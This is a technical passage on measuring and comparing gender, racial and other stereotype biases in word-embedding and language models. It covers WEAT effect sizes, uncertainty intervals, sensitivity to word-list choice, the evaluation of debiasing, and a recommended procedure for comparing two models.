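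As an alternative to a single number, Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak fit a Bayesian model to all the individual cosine distances (1 minus the cosine). A Bayesian model starts with a range of plausible values for each unknown quantity and narrows it using the data. For each target word, theirs estimates four average distances:

- to attributes that a stereotype links with the word's own group, such as *nurse* for *she*;
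- to attributes that a stereotype links with another group, such as *manager* for *she*;
- to neutral descriptions of people;
- to unrelated neutral words.

The model is hierarchical, meaning that it estimates an average for each word and one for all words together. It pulls each word's estimate towards the overall average, which makes the estimate less sensitive to a few unusual cosines. It gives a range for every estimate instead of a single score for the whole test.

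They applied this to embeddings trained on Google News, web text (GloVe) and Reddit. For flowers and insects, the associated attributes were only slightly closer than the others. For religion, attributes from a religion's own stereotype were not systematically closer than those from stereotypes about other religions. In the Reddit embedding, gendered words were on average about 0.6 from the job words that fit their stereotype, about 0.6 from the job words of the opposite stereotype, and about 0.9 from neutral words. Without both comparisons, a reader could easily mistake a general closeness between people and jobs for a gender stereotype.

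The method has two weaknesses for comparing embeddings. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak judge differences by whether 89 per cent intervals overlap. They admit this is crude, because two quantities can differ clearly even if their intervals overlap slightly. Their model also has no term for the individual attribute words. If *nurse* is close to every word for a person, the model treats each of those cosines as separate evidence, so its intervals may be too narrow.

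### Uncertainty from the training text

A word's vector is an estimate from a limited number of examples, so d would be uncertain even if everyone agreed on the word lists. *Statistical Uncertainty in Word Embeddings* (Vallebueno, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2024) measures this uncertainty for GloVe with a method called GloVe-V.

GloVe learns two vectors for each word: one for the word itself and a "context" vector for when it occurs as another word's neighbour. If the context vectors and correction terms stay fixed, finding the vector for word i is a weighted linear regression that predicts the logarithms of its co-occurrence counts. The usual regression formula then gives a covariance matrix for the vector:

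Σᵢ = σᵢ² · [sum of f(Xᵢⱼ) vⱼ vⱼᵀ over all neighbours j]^(−1)

Here σᵢ² is the variance of the regression's errors, vⱼ is the context vector of neighbour j, and f(Xᵢⱼ) is GloVe's weight for the count for i and j. A rare word has few neighbours, so the sum is small and its inverse is large. To get an interval for d, the tester draws a new vector for each word from that word's distribution, recomputes d and repeats this many times.

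Vallebueno and colleagues trained GloVe on American texts from 1900 to 1999 and ran three gender tests. The test that paired names with career and family words gave the highest effect size (d). It was significantly higher than the effect size for mathematics and arts (p < 0.001), but not significantly higher than the one for science and arts (p = 0.11). From the effect sizes alone, a reader would probably have ranked careers above science.

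These comparisons are between tests in one model, but the same method can compare two GloVe models. The researchers also measured how closely Asian surnames were associated with words for outsiders, such as *bizarre*, in each decade. They found no significant trend and suggest checking the trends that earlier studies reported.

The intervals cover only the uncertainty from sparse counts, not from the choice of documents, the training settings, errors in the context vectors or the choice of test words. Two models trained separately could therefore differ by more than the intervals indicate. The method also works only for words that have more distinct neighbours than the vectors have dimensions. In a corpus of *New York Times* articles, only 36 per cent of words met this condition when the vectors had 300 dimensions, compared with 96 per cent when they had 50.

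### Repeated tests with random attribute words

Gray, Milanova and Wu, in *Enhancing Bias Assessment for Complex Term Groups in Language Embedding Models*, propose SD-WEAT, which pools the two attribute lists, draws four words at random, splits them into two pairs and computes the WEAT effect size d. It repeats this 100 times and uses the standard deviation of the effect sizes as the bias score. On GloVe, this score correlated at 0.786 with the usual d across the ten original tests.

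SD-WEAT is a separate score with no sign, not an error bar for d, despite its name. Each random pair of attribute sets is equally likely to appear in either order, so positive and negative effect sizes are equally common whichever way the stereotype runs. For mathematics and arts with gender terms, GloVe and BioBERT, a version of BERT trained on biomedical text, had SD-WEAT scores of 0.69 and 0.68, although their usual effect sizes were 1.06 and −0.36.

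The correlation of 0.786 is also weak evidence about comparisons between models, because it comes from ten tests on one model. With so few tests, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.95.

The control experiment is more useful. Gray and colleagues repeated the procedure with attribute words drawn at random from GloVe's vocabulary. GloVe's score of 0.69 for mathematics and arts was lower than almost all the scores from random words. Mathematics words and arts words differ in many ways, so many arbitrary pairs of attribute sets can separate them. A large d for gender is therefore stronger evidence if random attribute words in the same model usually give a smaller d.

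They also trained nine versions each of fastText, GloVe, word2vec and BERT, using three samples of Wikipedia and three random seeds per sample. The usual d varied least in fastText and most in BERT. SD-WEAT varied less than d in every type of model, which they interpret as greater reliability. This may be partly because SD-WEAT ignores sign. If d were 0.5 in one version of a model and −0.5 in another, the two versions could have almost the same SD-WEAT score.

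Retraining of this kind is the best way to find out whether two training methods lead to different biases. Outsiders usually cannot do this for large pretrained models, because they have only one version of each. Comparing two such models can show that their vectors differ, but not that the training methods would produce the same difference again.

### Changing the attribute words

The choice of words can matter more than this noise. Ethayarajh and colleagues compared *door* with *curtain*, using one word in each target set and each attribute set.

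| Attribute words (A and B) | Difference between word scores | d | p | Published verdict on *door* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *masculine*, *feminine* | 0.021 | 2.0 | 0.0 | More male |
| *girlish*, *boyish* | −0.042 | −2.0 | 0.5 | Inconclusive |
| *woman*, *man* | 0.071 | 2.0 | 0.0 | More female |

When each target set has one word, the effect size d is always 2 or −2, even for *dog* and *cat*, whose association scores differed by only 0.001 when the attribute words were *womanly* and *manly*.

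There are only two ways to label two target words, so p can only be 0 or 0.5, yet Ethayarajh and colleagues call the results with p = 0 highly significant. The raw differences are more informative. *Door* leans more male than *curtain* with two of the attribute pairs and more female with the third, which gives the largest difference.

Lists of 25 words are less fragile, but different lists can still give very different results. España-Bonet and Barrón-Cedeño (2022), in *The (Undesired) Attenuation of Human Biases by Multilinguality*, studied 16 types of embedding in nine languages. They used two tests of preferences they expected to find everywhere: flowers over insects, and musical instruments over weapons. They asked native speakers to write their own lists because other researchers' translations of the original English lists had problems, such as *fiddle* and *violin* both becoming *violín*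 in Spanish. This produced 82 sets, including 24 in Italian, 24 in German and five in English.

These sets are all reasonable versions of the same test, yet the effect size d varied widely between them. In one English model, the results from three of the five sets were compatible with no bias at the 95 per cent level. Effect sizes were generally higher with the translated lists than with the new ones, but the difference was not significant.

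To estimate the uncertainty from a single set, the researchers used a bootstrap. For each set, they drew new lists of the same length at random from the originals 5,000 times, allowing repeats, and computed d again each time.

The study gives stronger evidence about the sign of a score than about how models rank. Static embeddings trained on one language tended to show the expected associations in all nine languages. Effect sizes were usually lower in multilingual versions, but the reduction was not significant when the researchers trained the models themselves on equal amounts of text. Contextual models, especially multilingual ones, gave values near zero or negative. They might lack these associations, but the researchers gave them single words outside of sentences, which such models may represent poorly.

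The method alone can change a model's score substantially. On the flowers and insects test, May and colleagues obtained a d of 0.22 for BERT, Guo and Caliskan 0.64, and Kurita and colleagues 0.67. The three studies put the words into sentences in different ways. If the scores of 0.22 and 0.67 came from different models, they would look like good evidence that one model was three times as biased as the other.

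España-Bonet and Barrón-Cedeño also label their effect sizes, from "very small" to "huge", using a scale made for Cohen's d. That scale doesn't fit WEAT, because a Cohen's d of 2.0, the threshold for "huge", corresponds to a WEAT effect size of only 1.41.

### Job postings in two embedding models

*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, from September 2026, compares how strongly 20 agentic and 20 communal job postings are associated with male and female terms. The last column of the table converts d into the gap between the two groups' average scores, measured in within-group standard deviations.

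| Text | Embedding model | d | p | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job titles | Gemma | 1.42 | 0.0005 | 2.0 |
| Job titles | Qwen3 | 1.45 | 0.0005 | 2.1 |
| Descriptions | Gemma | 1.01 | 0.0015 | 1.2 |
| Descriptions | Qwen3 | 1.45 | 0.0005 | 2.1 |

The sign of d is well supported, since agentic postings lean more male than communal ones in both models and for both kinds of text. The study also concludes from this that communal postings lean female. This doesn't follow, because d could have the same value even if every posting leaned male.

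The study doesn't support ranking the two models on job titles, because their effect sizes are almost equal and the study didn't test the difference. The p-values don't support a ranking either, because with 2,000 random divisions they can only vary in steps of 0.0005.

For descriptions, the gap is 0.9 standard deviations wider in Qwen3, which is large enough to take seriously. If each model had scored its own random sample of 40 postings, this difference would have a standard error of about 0.5 and would fall just short of significance. But both models scored the same postings, so a paired test could be more precise. Even a significant result would show only that Qwen3 separates the two groups more cleanly, not that its associations are stronger.

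The study's other experiments are a reason not to read d as a measure of harm. Six chat models acted as recruiters and rated, on a ten-point scale, how strongly they would recommend each job to a candidate. When they saw only the descriptions, they rated the agentic jobs 0.69 points lower than the communal ones for women. The wording had no significant effect when they saw only the titles, even though the titles had the higher d in the Gemma embeddings. Different models produced the embeddings, so these results don't directly contradict each other.

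### Skin tones in emojis

*Digital Skin, Digital Bias* (Li, Meka and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models associate emojis of lighter or darker people with "good" or "bad" emojis. It compared two skin tones at a time for up to 82 roles, such as professions, and averaged d over the roles.

Each target set in this test contains a single emoji, so d is again either 2 or −2. Every average in the study's table matches a whole number of roles scoring 2 and the rest scoring −2, so it reflects only how many roles had a positive or negative d. The table below gives these counts for light against dark skin, along with a second test in which the skin tones were the target sets and the attributes came from Caliskan and colleagues' original tests.

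| Model | Mean d over roles | Roles where the light emoji leans "good" | Mean d over the original tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| emoji2vec | −0.29 | 3 of 7 | 0.41 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.61 | 74 of 82 | −0.30 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.22 | 66 of 82 | −0.47 |
| Mistral-7B | −1.46 | 11 of 82 | 0.20 |
| Qwen-2-1.5B | 1.66 | 75 of 82 | 0.24 |

The first two columns show how often one tone leans further towards "good" than the other. For example, the light emoji leans further in most roles in Qwen but in few in Mistral. The averages don't measure size, and the gap between Gemma and Qwen comes from a single role.

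The 82 roles also don't provide independent evidence, because they all use the same two skin-tone modifiers and the same "good" and "bad" emojis. One quirk in how a model represents a modifier could determine most of the signs.

The last column is harder to interpret because it averages over different kinds of bias, including gender, race and age bias. Opposite biases can cancel out, so an average near zero is poor evidence that a model treats the tones equally.

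Only Qwen's score has the same sign in both tests. Li and colleagues conclude from the second test that Mistral prefers lighter skin tones and that Gemma and Llama prefer darker ones, but the first test's comparison of light and dark gives the opposite result for all three. These results support claims about particular tests, but not a general claim that any of these three models favours one tone.

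### Before and after debiasing

Testing a debiasing method means comparing the original model with the altered one, so all the problems of comparing separate models apply. The effect size d is particularly likely to mislead here, because it doesn't change when every word's score shrinks by the same factor.

In the worked example with *salary*, *office*, *wedding* and *home*, career words scored 0.16 higher than family words on average. The table shows three ways debiasing could reduce this difference to 0.032. The normalised difference is the difference divided by the attribute distance.

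| Vectors | Difference | Attribute distance | Normalised difference | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.86 |
| Every target word leans a fifth as far | 0.032 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 1.86 |
| Only the gender terms move closer together | 0.032 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 1.86 |
| The two groups move closer, but the scatter within each stays | 0.032 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.90 |

The four columns together distinguish the three cases. A reader who looked only at d would conclude that the first two methods had failed completely, while the raw difference alone would make all three look equally successful.

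This helps explain why, as Responsibly reports, WEAT still finds a gender bias in word2vec after Bolukbasi and colleagues' debiasing method has removed each neutral word's component along a gender direction, g. Responsibly suggests that WEAT may measure bias "in a more profound sense".

There is a simpler explanation. The direction g comes from differences between paired words, so it needn't be the same as WEAT's bias direction, â − b̂. If the angle between the two is φ, removing g from a target word w leaves a score of

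s(w′, A, B) = ‖â − b̂‖ · sin φ · cos(w′, h)

where w′ is the altered vector and h is the part of the bias direction at right angles to g, scaled to length 1. At an angle of 18°, sin φ is 0.31, so no target word can score further from zero than 31 per cent of the attribute distance. But sin φ multiplies every score equally, so d cancels it. If the career and family words differ consistently along h, d can be as high as before, even if little of the original association remains.

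A low score after debiasing can also be misleading. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, removing the differences between chosen word pairs is equivalent to training on text that is unbiased with respect to those pairs. This guarantee doesn't cover other pairs, so debiasing with *man* and *woman* may leave an association with *policeman* and *policewoman*, because the difference between the first two words can point in a different direction from the difference between the second two. A fair test should therefore include some attribute words not used in the debiasing.

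An average can also hide changes in individual words. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak examined a Reddit embedding before and after debiasing for religion. The usual score for this method is the average cosine distance between target and attribute words, and its developers treat a value of 1 as unbiased. Debiasing raised the score from 0.859 to 0.934, an apparent improvement, but it reversed which stereotypes were closer to *christian* and *jew* and hardly changed the pattern for *muslim*. It also moved neutral descriptions of people, which had not needed debiasing.

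The original value of 0.859 was not clearly a sign of bias either, because it corresponds to an average cosine of about 0.14, and 44 per cent of the cosines with neutral control words were further from zero than that. A report on debiasing should therefore include the scores of individual words and of control words, as well as the raw difference, the attribute distance and d.

### Recommendations from research on prompts

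Researchers who test chat models with questions have a similar problem. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, June 2026) examines two kinds of question. An isolated question concerns one person or group, such as whether a school should hire Mary as a mathematics teacher. A comparative question makes the model choose between Mary and James.

The scale for each model's preference runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means equal treatment. In most tests, the same models showed much stronger preferences with comparative questions, which required a choice, than with isolated questions. The form of the question could also reverse the models' ranking. In a test of whether models attribute toxic sentences to men or women, the size of the preference with isolated questions was about 1.00 for OSS-120B and 0.15 for Qwen3-30B. With comparative questions, it was 0.85 for OSS-120B and 0.97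 for Qwen3-30B.

Marcuzzi and colleagues make several recommendations:

- Researchers should use comparative questions as a stress test for hidden biases.
- Developers should treat systems that compare people as higher-risk, and should add safeguards or ask about each person separately where possible.
- Nobody should treat isolated questions as a cure for bias, because the model's associations remain.
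- Evaluators should not use the rate at which a model declines to answer as a measure of fairness. When models did answer, their preferences were often as strong as before.
- Anyone deploying a model should use several benchmarks and test the particular application.

These experiments used prompts rather than vectors, so they don't show which embedding score is best. But the reversed ranking is a good reason to keep every detail of a test the same for both models, and to repeat the comparison with a second form of the test before ranking the models.

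### A procedure for comparing two models

Two models can differ in more ways than one number can measure, so a sound comparison includes several. The following steps require only the vectors and a short program.

1. Choose the word lists before computing any scores, and use identical lists for both models. If a word is missing from one model, remove it from both. For contextual models, also use the same sentences and the same rule for choosing a layer.
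2. Report the raw word score of every target word, and the difference between the averages for X and Y.
3. Report the attribute distance in each model, computed from vectors scaled to length 1.
4. Report d and its p-value, and state which formula for the standard deviation the calculation used.
5. Report a normalised score. For a particular stereotype, divide the difference between the averages by the attribute distance. For bias in any direction, use SAME.
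6. Compute the same normalised score with many random pairs of word lists in place of A and B, and report its typical size in each model.
7. Compute an interval for the difference between the two models on each score.
8. Repeat the comparison with at least one other reasonable set of words.

A paired bootstrap can provide the intervals in the seventh step. The tester draws new versions of the four word lists at random from the originals, allowing repeats, then scores both models on the same new lists and subtracts one score from the other. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95 per cent of the differences form the interval. Both models need the same lists because an unusual word often shifts both scores in the same direction, and the subtraction then cancels part of the shift.

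The bootstrap needs lists of reasonable length, since four words are too few to estimate how much other words would change the result. Repeated words also make a list look more uniform than it is, which slightly inflates the attribute distance. With the 25-word lists from the earlier example, it would rise from about 0.56 to 0.58. The interval covers only the choice of words, so where possible the tester should also retrain each model several times, or use GloVe-V for GloVe vectors.

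Making more comparisons also raises the chance of a false positive. If a tester compares two equally biased models on ten independent tests, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one difference will be significant at the 5 per cent level. The tester should either choose one main test in advance or apply a stricter threshold.

The following invented results for career and family words show how to read such a report.

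| Quantity | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between average word scores | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Attribute distance | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Normalised difference | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Typical normalised difference with random word lists, ignoring sign | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Normalised difference as a multiple of the random one | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| Effect size d | 1.2 | 1.5 |

Career words lean more male than family words in both models. The raw difference is larger in model 1, but only because its male and female terms are further apart. When each difference is divided by the model's attribute distance, model 2 has the larger one. Model 2 also has the higher d, so it separates career words from family words more cleanly. But its word vectors also have stronger associations with arbitrary contrasts, and relative to those, the gender association is larger in model 1.

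Suppose the 95 per cent interval for model 2's normalised difference minus model 1's runs from −0.04 to 0.14. Because the data are compatible with no difference on that score, the tester should report that both models have the stereotype but that the test doesn't show which has it more strongly. If the interval ran from 0.02 to 0.08, the tester could say that career and family words lie further apart along the gender direction in model 2, but should add that this ranking reverses after adjusting for how strongly each model's vectors align with random contrasts.
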